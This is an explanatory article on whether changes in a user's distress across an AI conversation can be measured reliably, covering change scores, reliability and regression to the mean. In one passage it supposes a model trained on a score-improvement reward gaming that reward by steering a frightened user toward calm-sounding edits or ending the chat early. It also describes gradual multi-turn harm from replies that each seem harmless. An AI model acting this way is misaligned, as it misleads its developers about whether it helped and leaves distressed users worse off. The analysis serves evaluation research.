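# Can changes in a user's state during an AI conversation be measured reliably?

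## What is measured when a user's state is tracked through a conversation

Many people now talk to AI systems about their troubles, and developers and researchers want to know whether the talking helps. They can seldom ask the user, so they score each user message for distress, sentiment or delusional language and track how the scores change from the start of the conversation to its end. They treat a fall in distress as a good sign for the AI and a rise as a bad one. The scores come from an automatic rater, which is either a language model with written instructions or a smaller classifier trained for the job. Researchers want to measure the user state, meaning what the person feels or believes at a given moment, but it never appears in the data, so they have to infer it.

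### An example in eight messages

Suppose a woman opens a chat with an assistant the evening before a meeting with her manager. She sends eight messages, and an automatic rater gives each one a turn score for distress, from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme).

| Message | What she writes | Turn score | Change from the message before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I sent a client the wrong figures and my manager wants to see me tomorrow. | 6 | |
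| 2 | I can't stop shaking. I think they'll fire me. | 8 | +2 |
| 3 | You say it's one mistake, but it's my second this year. | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | I haven't told my husband. I feel sick about it. | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | I suppose I could bring the corrected figures with me. | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | Can you help me write down what happened, in order? | 4 | −2 |
| 7 | That's good. Shorter, please. | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | Thanks. Still dreading it, but I'll try to sleep. | 5 | +2 |

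The first score, 6, is the baseline. The change score is the end score minus the baseline, so 5 − 6 = −1. The last column holds the turn-to-turn changes, which also add up to −1. Their sum always equals the change score, because every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once.

The slope is the average change per turn, taken from the straight line that best fits all eight scores. The calculation multiplies each message's distance from the middle of the conversation (−3.5 for the first message, −2.5 for the second, up to +3.5 for the last) by that message's score and adds the results, which gives −21. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances, 42, gives a slope of −0.5 points per turn. The fitted line starts at 7.5 and ends at 4, a fall of 3.5 points.

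Her distress fell by 1 point according to the change score and by 3.5 according to the slope, and it rose by 2 in the last step. All three figures are calculated correctly. The change score ignores six of the eight scores and depends heavily on where the conversation stops. If she had logged off after message 7, it would have been −3. The slope uses all eight scores but assumes that distress changes steadily, which it didn't here. The turn-to-turn changes show that the biggest drop came when she began to prepare for the meeting, but each is calculated from only two scores.

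### Why count change at all

Measuring change requires a baseline score as well as a final one, because a final score of 5 is a four-point drop for a user who started at 9 and a four-point rise for one who started at 1. Subtracting the baseline compares each user with themselves and removes any error that stays constant for that user. For example, if the rater mistakes a user's blunt style for two extra points of distress in both the first and last scores, the subtraction cancels the error.

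Looking within each person also matters because a group average can hide the people who are doing badly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) takes this point from research on adolescents. Time on social media was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

Comparing a user with their own earlier state is still much weaker than comparing them with a control group. The woman in the example might have calmed down just as much by phoning a friend. Li and colleagues raise the same problem for a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant, since the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. They also point out that change is not in itself a sign of harm, because people often ask for advice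 in order to change their minds. Someone has to specify which outcome counts as bad before anyone can interpret a rise or fall.

Change measures might also pick up harm that no single message shows. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, yet across sessions the user may find it increasingly hard to consider other explanations. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) uses the term multi-turn harm for damage that arises only through gradual exposure, and single-turn harm for damage caused by one bad output. Clinicians describe a similar pattern in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, where Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues write that a minority of chatbot users appear to drift over days or weeks toward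 delusions or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point. They argue that safety tests that grade only the last reply will miss this drift, and they want evaluators to score the whole dialogue.

Some researchers measure the slope of a change over a conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026), for instance, reports slopes of delusion-related language in simulated users, which are language models playing a person. The shape of the change matters too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) sorted simulated conversations by how concerning the chatbot's behaviour became. Some escalated gradually, some escalated early and stayed high, and some rose and then recovered. Those scores describe the chatbot, but a user's distress could also rise and recover, and a change score from start to end would then be near zero.

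### State, expression and score

Message 7 in the example reads "That's good. Shorter, please." and gets a 3. The woman may have calmed down, or she may have been as frightened as before but busy editing for the moment. Her fear is the state, and whatever part of it shows in her writing is the expression. The rater scores the expression, so the 3 can misrepresent her fear if her words don't reflect it accurately or if the rater misjudges them.

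A better rater cannot fix the first kind of failure. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists or other clinicians, argue that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, because two users may write much the same thing while one is agitated and the other calm, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared writers' own emotion labels with those assigned by others. They had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark which of 28 categories (27 emotions plus "neutral") each post expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Having 28 categories makes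 disagreement easy, and the language models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. Still, the human readers mostly did worse than the models, which suggests that the posts left out part of what the writers meant.

The second kind of failure occurred in a study of Crisis Text Line, a non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, analysed 2,478 of its conversations about grief with Black texters. A small language model assigns each message one of 37 emotions, a lexicon converts the emotion into a valence between 0 and 1 (how pleasant it is), and the distress score is 1 minus the valence. One texter wrote about feeling so alone, keeping it from the kids, and having only a son who understood. The model labelled the message "hopeful", on the ground that the son understood. It missed the loneliness the texter had described,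 so the distress score would fall even though the distress was plain. The message was in African American Language, a variety of English. Gong and colleagues warn that labels on such messages are likely to be unreliable, though they judge the messages too rare to change the overall patterns. The problem is more serious when scoring individuals, because the errors repeatedly affect the same people.

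The score also depends on how it is calculated. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 30-day trial of digital tools that teach mindfulness skills to students. A trained classifier estimates the probabilities that a message is negative, neutral or positive, and the score is 0 times the first probability plus 5 times the second plus 10 times the third. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 give 4.5. The score doesn't distinguish a message that the classifier finds certainly neutral from one that it finds equally likely to be negative or positive, because both score 5.

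Ye and colleagues state that this score describes the language and not the user's emotional state, and their results support that caution. Text sentiment rose by an average of 4.28 among students using the specialised program and 1.59 among those using a general chatbot, but the students' own mood ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 42 students, spread over three groups, finished the trial, so it could have missed a real difference in mood, though a large difference in text sentiment was still detectable.

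Text can still provide some information about a user's state. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a companion program's estimates from everyday narration correlated strongly with people's own reports of how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, but only weakly (0.236) with their reports of arousal, meaning how activated they were. When the program's estimates were wrong, they more often had the right direction but the wrong size. This suggests that an estimate that someone feels better deserves more trust than an estimate that she feels three points better.

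### Observed score, true score and error

Psychologists have worked with noisy scores for more than a century, and their basic tool is classical test theory. It splits every score in two:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that the measure would give over many repetitions under the same conditions. The error on one occasion is the observed score minus the true score, and it averages zero over many repetitions. Suppose the woman wrote her first message a hundred times, in the same mood but in slightly different words, and the scores averaged 6.8. Then 6.8 is her true score, and the observed 6 contains an error of −0.8.

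The name "true score" is a little misleading, because a true score is not the user's true state. If the rater always takes a request for edits as a sign of calm, repeating the rating will not reveal the mistake, because the same misreading enters every repetition and becomes part of the average, which the theory calls the true score. The estimate of error also depends on what counts as a repetition. A rater that returns the same number every time it reads an identical message appears to have no error, but this doesn't show how much the number would have changed if the user had phrased the message differently.

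Across many users, as long as the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) Reliability is the share that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

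Suppose a general assistant's users differ widely in distress, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the same rater scores users of a crisis line, where nearly everyone is in distress and the true scores have a standard deviation of only 1, the errors are the same size but the reliability falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5.

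Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, attributes much confusion to people taking "reliability" to mean the size of the errors, when the coefficient they compute also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. A reliability of 0.8 for a rater therefore depends on both the rater and the test population, and may not hold for other users.

### Three uses, and the accuracy each needs

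The least demanding use of a change measure is to describe the average conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) did this by comparing the sentiment of users' early and late messages. Averaging over many conversations greatly reduces random error. If the error in one conversation's change score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the error in the average of 10,000 conversations has a standard deviation of 0.015. An effect can therefore be clear in a group even when individual scores are unreliable. Krajcsi gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells some other colour. The interference appears even in small samples, but a person's result is often a poor predictor of their next one.

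However, averaging does not remove an error that has the same direction in every conversation. If people generally write more practically toward the end, and the rater mistakes a practical tone for calm, distress will seem to fall across conversations. More data will make the estimate of that fall more precise without correcting the error.

Comparing two groups, such as the users of two assistants, is harder than describing one. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) shows that random error leaves the raw difference between such groups unbiased but shrinks the standardised difference, which is measured in standard deviations. The true standardised difference is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.5, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations shows up as about 0.42. Researchers then need more users to detect it, and may wrongly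 conclude that two assistants are alike.

The second use is to flag a single conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes one such decision. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user may have discussed self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern. A change measure used in such a decision would have to be right about that one person, because its errors could not be averaged out over other conversations. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, an observed score of 6 is compatible with a true score from about 4 to 8. A common convention in psychological testing is to accept a reliability of 0.7 in early research but require at least 0.9 for scores used to make important decisions about individuals.

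Different errors matter when the score is used to train a model. *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model in conversations with a simulated user, and part of the reward is the improvement in the user's predicted emotional-state score from start to finish. Random error is tolerable, since training averages over many conversations. Errors that the model's own replies can cause are dangerous, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including replies that raise the score without improving the person's state. In the eight-message example, a model could earn reward by steering a frightened user toward editing, which scores as calm. It could also earn reward for a 3-point improvement instead of a 1-point one by getting her to leave after message 7, before she mentions that she is still dreading the meeting.

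## The reliability of the difference between two scores

A change score contains the measurement errors of both the baseline and the end score, and subtraction removes only the error they share. Subtraction also removes much of the true difference between users, because people who begin a conversation more distressed usually end it more distressed too. A change score can therefore have more error and less true variation than either score alone, so change scores can have poor reliability even when the rater's individual scores are reliable. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how often this happens.

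### Deriving the formula

Call the baseline X and the end score Y. Each is a true score plus an error, so the change score splits in the same way:

Y − X = (true Y − true X) + (error in Y − error in X)

The reliability of the difference between two scores is the variance of the true change divided by the variance of the observed change.

The variance of any difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If sX and sY are the standard deviations of the observed scores and r12 is the correlation between them, then

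variance of observed change = sX² + sY² − 2 r12 sX sY

Now let r11 be the reliability of the baseline and r22 the reliability of the end score. The true baselines have a variance of r11 sX² and the true end scores have a variance of r22 sY². The covariance stays the same, as long as the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, because unrelated errors add nothing to it. So

variance of true change = r11 sX² + r22 sY² − 2 r12 sX sY

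Dividing the true variance by the observed variance gives the general formula:

reliability of change = (r11 sX² + r22 sY² − 2 r12 sX sY) ÷ (sX² + sY² − 2 r12 sX sY)

If the scores are equally spread out at the start and at the end, the same variance appears in every term and cancels:

reliability of change = (r11 + r22 − 2 r12) ÷ (2 − 2 r12)

The general assistant described earlier has a true variance of 4, an error variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8. If these figures hold at both the start and the end, the reliability of the change score depends on the correlation between start and end.

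| Start-end correlation | Variance of observed change | Variance of true change | Variance of error | Reliability of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The error variance is 2 in every row, because each change score contains two errors with a variance of 1. The rows differ in how much users' true changes vary. With a correlation of 0.3, some users calm down a great deal while others get worse. When the correlation is 0.8, every user truly changes by the same amount, which could be zero or five points, and all the observed differences between their change scores are error.

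The formula can therefore be written more simply:

reliability of change = variance of true change ÷ (variance of true change + both error variances)

This form also shows how hard it is to reach the reliability of 0.9 that psychologists usually want for important decisions about individuals. With an error variance of 2, the true changes would need a variance of 18. In this example their variance can be at most 16, which would require the users to swap places completely, with the most distressed becoming the calmest. Even then the reliability would be 0.89.

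The general formula matters when the variance of the scores differs between start and end. At the crisis line described earlier, the true baselines have a variance of 1. Suppose some users calm down and others don't, so the true end scores have a variance of 4. If the error variance is 1 each time, the reliabilities are 0.5 at the start and 0.8 at the end. With a correlation of 0.5 between the true scores, their covariance is 1 and the true change has a variance of 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. The reliability of the change is then 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.6, which is higher than that of the baseline. The equal-variance formula would have given 0.49.

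### The case against change scores and the defence

*The Measurement of Growth* (Lord, 1956) uses a numerical example to show how badly plain subtraction can estimate a student's gain, and derives a regression formula to replace it. When the two scores have equal spreads and equal reliabilities, the formula moves each observed change toward the average change. Suppose distress scores fall by 1 point on average and one user's score falls by 4. If the change score has a reliability of 0.33, the formula keeps only a third of the 3-point difference from the average, so the best estimate of the user's true change is a fall of 2 points.

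In *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* (1958), Lord worked out how often judgments about individual students would be correct at each level of reliability, and concluded that even a difference with very low reliability could be quite useful. If true changes and errors both follow a normal distribution, a change score with a reliability of 0.33 correctly identifies whether a user's change was above or below average about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a reliability of 0.71, this rises to 82%. Such accuracy may be enough for choosing which conversations a researcher reads first, but hardly for deciding which users to contact.

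Cronbach and Furby (1970) made the best-known attack on gain scores in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, calling them "rarely useful, no matter how they may be adjusted or refined". Their argument went beyond reliability. They listed the purposes for which researchers calculate gain scores and tried to show that each has a better method. Researchers who randomly assign people to two treatments can compare the end scores, adjusting for the baseline, without calculating anyone's change. With only one group, the difference between its average baseline and its average end score is already the best estimate of the average true change. To learn what kind of person improves most, researchers can predict the end score from the baseline and other starting information.

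Cronbach and Furby kept a kind of change score only for picking out individuals. They recommended looking for people whose estimated true end score is much higher or lower than their starting information predicts, rather than using the raw difference. Even then, they warned, it is very hard to rule out luck as the cause of an unexpected gain.

Rogosa, Brandt and Zimowski (1982) proposed studying change through each person's own growth curve. Rogosa and Willett (1983) then set out to demonstrate the reliability of the difference score with an algebraic argument and a worked example. Willett, summarising these papers on the Harvard Graduate School of Education page *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, calls it a myth that difference scores are always unreliable. According to the course notes *Critique of Difference Scores*, much of the criticism assumes that each person has the same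 true score on both occasions. Under that assumption, any difference between a person's two observed scores is error, so the reliability of the difference is zero.

*Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) pointed out that most of the case against change scores rested on theory and that few researchers had measured their reliability. Textbooks usually assumed that scores were equally spread at the start and at the end, which is the case where the change score is least reliable if the two scores are equally reliable. An effective treatment often changes the spread, because it affects some people more than others. Converting both sets of scores to standard scores, as researchers often do, makes the spreads equal and can make the change look less reliable than it was.

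Some of Williams and Zimmerman's examples are less helpful than they look. When the end scores have ten times the standard deviation of the baselines, they calculate a reliability of 0.89 for the change, close to the 0.9 they assumed for the end scores. But if everyone starts at nearly the same level, subtracting the baseline shifts every end score by nearly the same amount, so the change score is practically the end score with a different zero point.

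Their more useful point is that random error lowers the start-end correlation as well as the reliability of the two scores, so a better rater would raise both. Textbook tables vary the reliability but hold the correlation fixed. Suppose a new rater raises the reliability of each score from 0.8 to 0.9 in the table's row for a correlation of 0.7. With the correlation fixed at 0.7, the formula gives a change reliability of 0.67. But the correlation would rise to about 0.79, so the change reliability would be only 0.53. Fixing the correlation also underestimates the change reliability for a worse rater. If the reliability of each score fell to 0.7, the formula would give zero, but the correct figure is 0.23.

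Two papers from 2026 show that the argument continues but has become narrower. In *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, Mohiyeddini (2026) argues that evaluators should replace difference scores with models of the whole course of change. Mohiyeddini concedes that change scores can be reliable if both measures are good and people truly differ enough in how they change. But careful evaluation, Mohiyeddini objects, tends to create the opposite conditions, because it uses a stable instrument twice within a short time on people who change only modestly. Mohiyeddini adds that most published studies report neither the reliabilities nor the start-end correlation, so readers cannot work out how reliable the change was.

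Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026) take a more favourable view of difference scores in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*. They review evidence that these scores can support valid conclusions, provided researchers choose a reliability index that suits the conclusion they want to draw. They also cite the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which call for reporting the reliability of a difference whenever someone interprets that difference and acts on it.

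The two camps use the same formula and disagree mainly about how much true change varies from person to person. Nobody can settle this in general for conversations with AI. Users may have little time to change in different ways in a ten-minute chat, but distress can change quickly, and one user may leave relieved while another leaves in tears. A developer with a log of turn scores can calculate the correlation between start and end scores immediately. Estimating the reliability of each score takes more work because it requires repeated measurements of the same state.

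### Precise averages and poor rankings

Suppose nearly every user becomes calmer by about 2 points, and the true changes have a standard deviation of half a point. With the same rater as before, the observed changes have a variance of 0.25 + 2 = 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. In 1,000 conversations, the average fall of 2 points is estimated precisely, with a standard error of about 0.05, but the reliability of the individual change scores is 0.25 ÷ 2.25, or 0.11.

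If the scores are normally distributed, about 90 of the 1,000 users will appear to have become more distressed, although almost none did. Researchers who search those 90 conversations for what the assistant did wrong will mostly be trying to explain random measurement error.

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains why this pattern is so common in psychology. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in nearly everyone and replicates across studies, whereas researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it ranks people consistently. Experimenters want people to respond alike because this makes the average precise, but ranking people requires them to differ. Tasks that experimenters have kept using for decades because they produce consistent effects are therefore likely to be poor at telling people apart.

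Hedge and colleagues had students do seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow and are slower when the arrows around it point the other way. In the first study, which analysed 47 students, reaction times had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40. The difference had a smaller measurement error, 15 milliseconds compared with 24 and 32 for the two reaction times. It was still less reliable because the subtraction had reduced the variation between students by an even larger proportion.

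One result from the same task supports the defenders of change scores. Students made few errors when the arrows agreed, so the baseline error rates hardly varied. In the second study, with 57 students, the difference in error rates was more reliable (0.72) than either error rate (0.37 and 0.58), as the unequal-variance formula would predict. The samples are small and the estimates are rough.

The flanker experiment compares two conditions, whereas here the comparison is between a user's state at the start and end of a conversation. The arithmetic is the same, but the paradox only arises if users respond alike, and an assistant may well calm some people and upset others. To check whether responses differ, a developer can subtract a good estimate of the error variance from the variance of the change scores, since even a precise average doesn't show how much users vary.

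The same problem can affect comparisons between groups. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues analysed a questionnaire that 1,517 students in 32 school districts answered before and after a teaching programme, and found that the change scores of individual students were more reliable than the average changes of districts. Averaging reduces error, but true change can also vary less between averages than between individuals. According to their variance estimates, it varied about nine times as much between students within a group as between districts. If twenty versions of an assistant barely differ, a developer's ranking of them by average change could be unreliable even with thousands of conversations for each version.

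If everyone improves by exactly the same amount, the reliability of the difference is zero however small the errors are. A reliability of zero therefore does not mean that a measure of change is imprecise. In *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, Williams and Zimmerman accept Collins's criticism that the usual formulas do not properly reflect how precisely a measure captures change within a person.

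Some psychologists went further and concluded that the reliability of a difference score doesn't matter for statistical tests. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, objected that the statistical model behind this conclusion rarely suits psychological data. For a fixed spread of true change, reducing measurement error increases both the test's power and the score's reliability, so a developer still has good reason to want a better rater.

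### Errors that the two scores share

The derivation assumed that the errors in the baseline and end scores are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same rater scores the same person twice within an hour. Cronbach and Furby call two scores "linked" if they come from the same sitting or the same observer, and expect linked scores to correlate more strongly than independent ones.

Suppose half of the rater's error variance comes from misreading each user's style in the same way at the start and at the end. That half cancels in the subtraction, so the error variance of the change falls from 2 to 1. If true change has a variance of 1, the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.5. But the shared misreading also raises the observed correlation between the two scores from 0.7 to 0.8, and the standard formula then gives a reliability of zero. Williams and Zimmerman warn that the standard formula underestimates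 reliability in such cases, and they give a longer one that includes the correlation between the errors.

Cronbach and Furby solve this by using two different correlations. They calculate the true variance in the top half of the formula using the correlation between independently obtained scores, here 0.7, and the observed variance in the bottom half using the linked correlation of 0.8. This gives (1.6 − 1.4) ÷ (2 − 1.6) = 0.5, the correct answer. The improvement holds only when both scores share the misreading. If a developer updates the rater between the first score and the last, the misreading may no longer cancel.

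Other repeated errors make change scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose a team checks its rater by running it twice on the same messages and finds a reliability of 0.95. Both runs use the same words, so this check misses any error caused by the wording. With a start-end correlation of 0.7, the formula gives a change reliability of 0.83. If the reliability across different wordings of the same state is 0.8, the correct figure is 0.33.

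Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues found this kind of inflation in their school data. When they left students or teaching groups out of the analysis of districts, they underestimated the error and therefore overestimated the reliability of the districts' change. The equivalent for conversations would be to assume that the wording of a message or the choice of rater introduces no error.

Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, describe generalizability theory, a way to deal with several sources of error at once. Researchers first estimate how much variance each source contributes, then calculate how many repeated measurements they need. For example, a developer could average the first three turn scores and the last three instead of using one of each. If the errors in the six scores are independent and the user's state holds steady within each set of three, the error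 variance of the change falls from 2 to 0.67. In the case with a true variance of 1, the reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.6. The gain comes from reducing errors that differ from message to message, since fixed misreadings of a user's style already cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

Cronbach and Furby also warn that the same test can draw on different psychological processes at different times, a problem that more messages won't solve. Users often describe what went wrong in their first message and say thank you in their last, so a rater may be judging two different kinds of writing and interpreting the difference as relief.

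### The reliable change index

Reliability describes a whole set of scores. To judge one user's change, it is more useful to know how large the measurement error is in points. The standard error of measurement gives this for a single score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

In the running example the observed variance is 5 and the reliability is 0.8, so the standard error is √5 × √0.2 = 1 point. A change score contains two such errors, and its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

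standard error of the difference = √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points

Jacobson and Truax (1991) divided a person's change by this number to obtain the reliable change index. Psychotherapy researchers use it to count how many patients improved by more than measurement error would readily explain. *Statistics for Evaluating Pre-post Change* (Estrada, Ferrer and Pardo, 2019) describes it as probably the most popular index of individual change. By convention, a change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which here means a change of more than 2.77 points. Since the rater gives whole numbers, a score has to change by at least 3 points.

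The woman who was dreading the meeting with her manager started at 6 and ended at 5. Her index is −1 ÷ 1.41 = −0.71, well within the range of error. If she had left after message 7, when her score was 3, her index would have been −3 ÷ 1.41 = −2.12, and she would have counted as reliably improved. The index accounts for error in the two scores but not for the choice of where to stop, so one more message was enough to change the result.

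If a user's true score did not change, and the errors are normally distributed with the assumed size, the index would fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Among 10,000 users who did not change, it would therefore classify roughly 250 as improved and 250 as worse. The chance that a user who passes the threshold has truly changed is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many users change. Passing the threshold also doesn't show that the AI caused the change or that the change matters to the person.

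Failing to pass is even weaker evidence, because a user whose distress truly falls by 2 points has only about a 29% chance of passing. For a true fall of 4 points, the chance is about 81%.

The threshold also depends on the reliability used to calculate it. Using the 0.95 from rerunning the rater on identical messages would lower the threshold from 2.77 points to 1.39, and many users would pass because of how they happened to phrase a message. The calculation assumes that the error is the same size for everyone, so the threshold will be too low for people whose writing the rater often misreads, such as the speakers of African American Language in the Crisis Text Line study.

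Estrada and colleagues replace the reliability with the correlation between start and end scores, because this produces fewer false positives. With a correlation of 0.7, the threshold rises to 3.39 points. When the start and end scores have equal spreads, this version divides a user's change by the standard deviation of everyone's changes. It treats real differences in how people change as error, so a user's change passes the threshold only if it is large compared with other people's changes.

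Researchers often report the percentage of people who changed reliably, which seems to describe individuals better than an average does. In the example where nearly everyone became calmer by about 2 points, around 30% of users would pass the 2.77-point threshold. Users felt much the same relief after the conversation whether or not they passed it, so the percentage doesn't show that the assistant helped three users in ten and did nothing for the rest. Estrada and colleagues simulated more than 400,000 samples for each of two study designs and found that the percentage of reliable changes closely tracks the average change, whatever the sample size or the shape of the distribution. The percentage is therefore mostly another way of expressing the average. For studies with a control group, Estrada and colleagues subtract the percentage who got worse from the percentage who improved in each group,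 then subtract the control group's result from the treated group's, because some of the control group will cross the threshold too.

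## Regression to the mean and the effect of the starting level

A control group's scores change partly because of random error, which a large sample doesn't always remove. Errors average close to zero across all users, but not across users selected for high distress scores, because a score is more likely to be high when its error is positive. The errors in these users' next scores average zero, so the group seems to calm down. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

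### The expected change from a given start

Suppose nothing acts on the group as a whole, so the scores have the same mean and the same spread at the start and at the end. If r is the correlation between start and end scores, the best straight-line prediction for a person who starts at x is

expected end score = mean + r (x − mean)

Subtracting x gives the expected change:

expected change = −(1 − r)(x − mean)

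Suppose sentiment is scored from −1 to +1, with a mean of 0 and a correlation of 0.5 between starting and ending scores. For users who start at −0.5, the expected change is −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25, so on average they "improve" to −0.25. Users who start at +0.5 "decline" by the same amount. An analyst who looks only at users who started unhappy will therefore find a clear improvement, even though the overall average stays at 0.

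If the spread changes, the formula uses r times the end standard deviation divided by the starting one. When this value is above 1, people who start far from the mean tend to move further from it. Children's body mass index follows this pattern, according to Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. From about the age of five, heavier children typically gain more, and the gap between children widens.

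Both rater error and ordinary changes of mood lower r. Scores for the general assistant described earlier have an observed variance of 5, of which 1 is rater error. Suppose 2.5 of the remaining 4 comes from lasting differences between users and 1.5 from passing moods, and that a user's mood at the end is unrelated to their mood at the start. Then the two scores correlate only because of the lasting differences, so r is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5. A perfect rater would raise r to 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.63, but users' scores would still move more than a third of the way to the mean on average.

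When rater error produces the fall in distress, the user never felt any better, whereas a user whose bad mood passes does feel better but might have improved as much without the AI. Chiolero and colleagues count both causes as measurement error because researchers can rarely separate them in practice. They warn that several blood pressure readings at one visit may miss much of a person's normal variation. Averaging a user's first three messages has the same limitation, since all three come from the same bad evening.

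### Why conversations are especially exposed

People often open a chat because something has just gone wrong. For example, a user's daily distress might be normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and they might open a chat only when it rises above 6. Their distress when they open a chat would then average 7.05. If distress has a correlation of 0.7 with distress an hour later, the later average would be 6.14. Distress would therefore fall by about 0.9 points on average, whether or not the user spent the hour chatting.

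In this case the average over the whole log falls because the users themselves chose which evenings appear in it. The log also has no scores from the evenings when they stayed away, so a developer can't use it to learn that their usual level is 4. Anthropic's finding that users' messages end slightly more positive than they begin could have the same explanation.

Analysts often introduce further selection by studying the conversations that open with the most distress. If scores are normally distributed, the most distressed tenth of users on the general assistant start about 3.9 points above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5 between opening and later scores, their average should fall by about 2 points even if the assistant has no effect.

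Measuring change from a user's worst message creates an apparent recovery even when the user's state never changes. Suppose a user sends eight messages in the same state, higher scores mean a worse state, and the rater's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the eight scores is 1.4 points too high and the other seven are 0.2 points too low, so a message that follows the worst one scores about 1.6 points lower on average. A study of how users recover after their "crisis point" would count this drop as a recovery, and a study that started from the calmest message would find an equally large relapse.

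### The built-in correlation between baseline and change

Developers may be pleased to find that the most distressed users improved most, since it suggests that the assistant helps where help is most needed. But the change score is the end score minus the baseline, so the baseline appears on both sides of the comparison. If both scores have standard deviation s, the covariance of the change with the baseline is r s² − s², or −(1 − r)s². The change itself has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

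correlation of change with baseline = −√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive this result and a version for unequal spreads. With equal spreads, the correlation between starting score and change is −0.32 when starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, −0.5 when they correlate at 0.5, and −0.71 when they are unrelated. On a distress scale, a negative correlation means that people who start with higher scores tend to fall more.

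Even good questionnaires produce a sizeable correlation of this kind. In *Evaluating the impact of an integrated KIPP and positive psychology course*, 116 university students in China answered questionnaires before and after a course. The start-end correlations were 0.82 for happiness and 0.74 for depression, so the formula gives built-in correlations of −0.30 and −0.36. A single chat message contains much less information than a questionnaire, so turn scores probably have lower start-end correlations and a stronger built-in effect.

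*Baseline cognitive status and adherence are associated with cognitive change* reports that, among 45 older adults who took language lessons, those with lower initial scores on a symbol-matching test gained more. The group's average score did not change. The correlation between initial and final scores was about 0.46, so the formula alone gives a correlation of −0.52 between baseline and change. The study found −0.56, which leaves almost nothing for the lessons to explain.

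A similar pattern appears in treatment for social anxiety. *Predicting treatment response to cognitive behavior therapy in social anxiety disorder* related improvement on the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale to scores on several baseline questionnaires. The association was 0.33 for the Liebowitz scale itself but only 0.05 for another inventory of social anxiety. If severe anxiety had led to greater improvement, we would expect the second inventory to predict it better than that. The Liebowitz baseline is also used to calculate the change score, which may explain its stronger association.

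Medical researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from such correlations before. Chiolero and colleagues describe trials of blood pressure drugs in which pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest pressure. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the association disappeared in analyses that seemed more suitable.

### Blomqvist's and Oldham's remedies

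Blomqvist (1977) tried to recover the relation between the true baseline and the true change. The method starts from the slope of a regression of change on baseline and corrects it with k, the share of the baseline variance that comes from error:

corrected slope = (observed slope + k) ÷ (1 − k)

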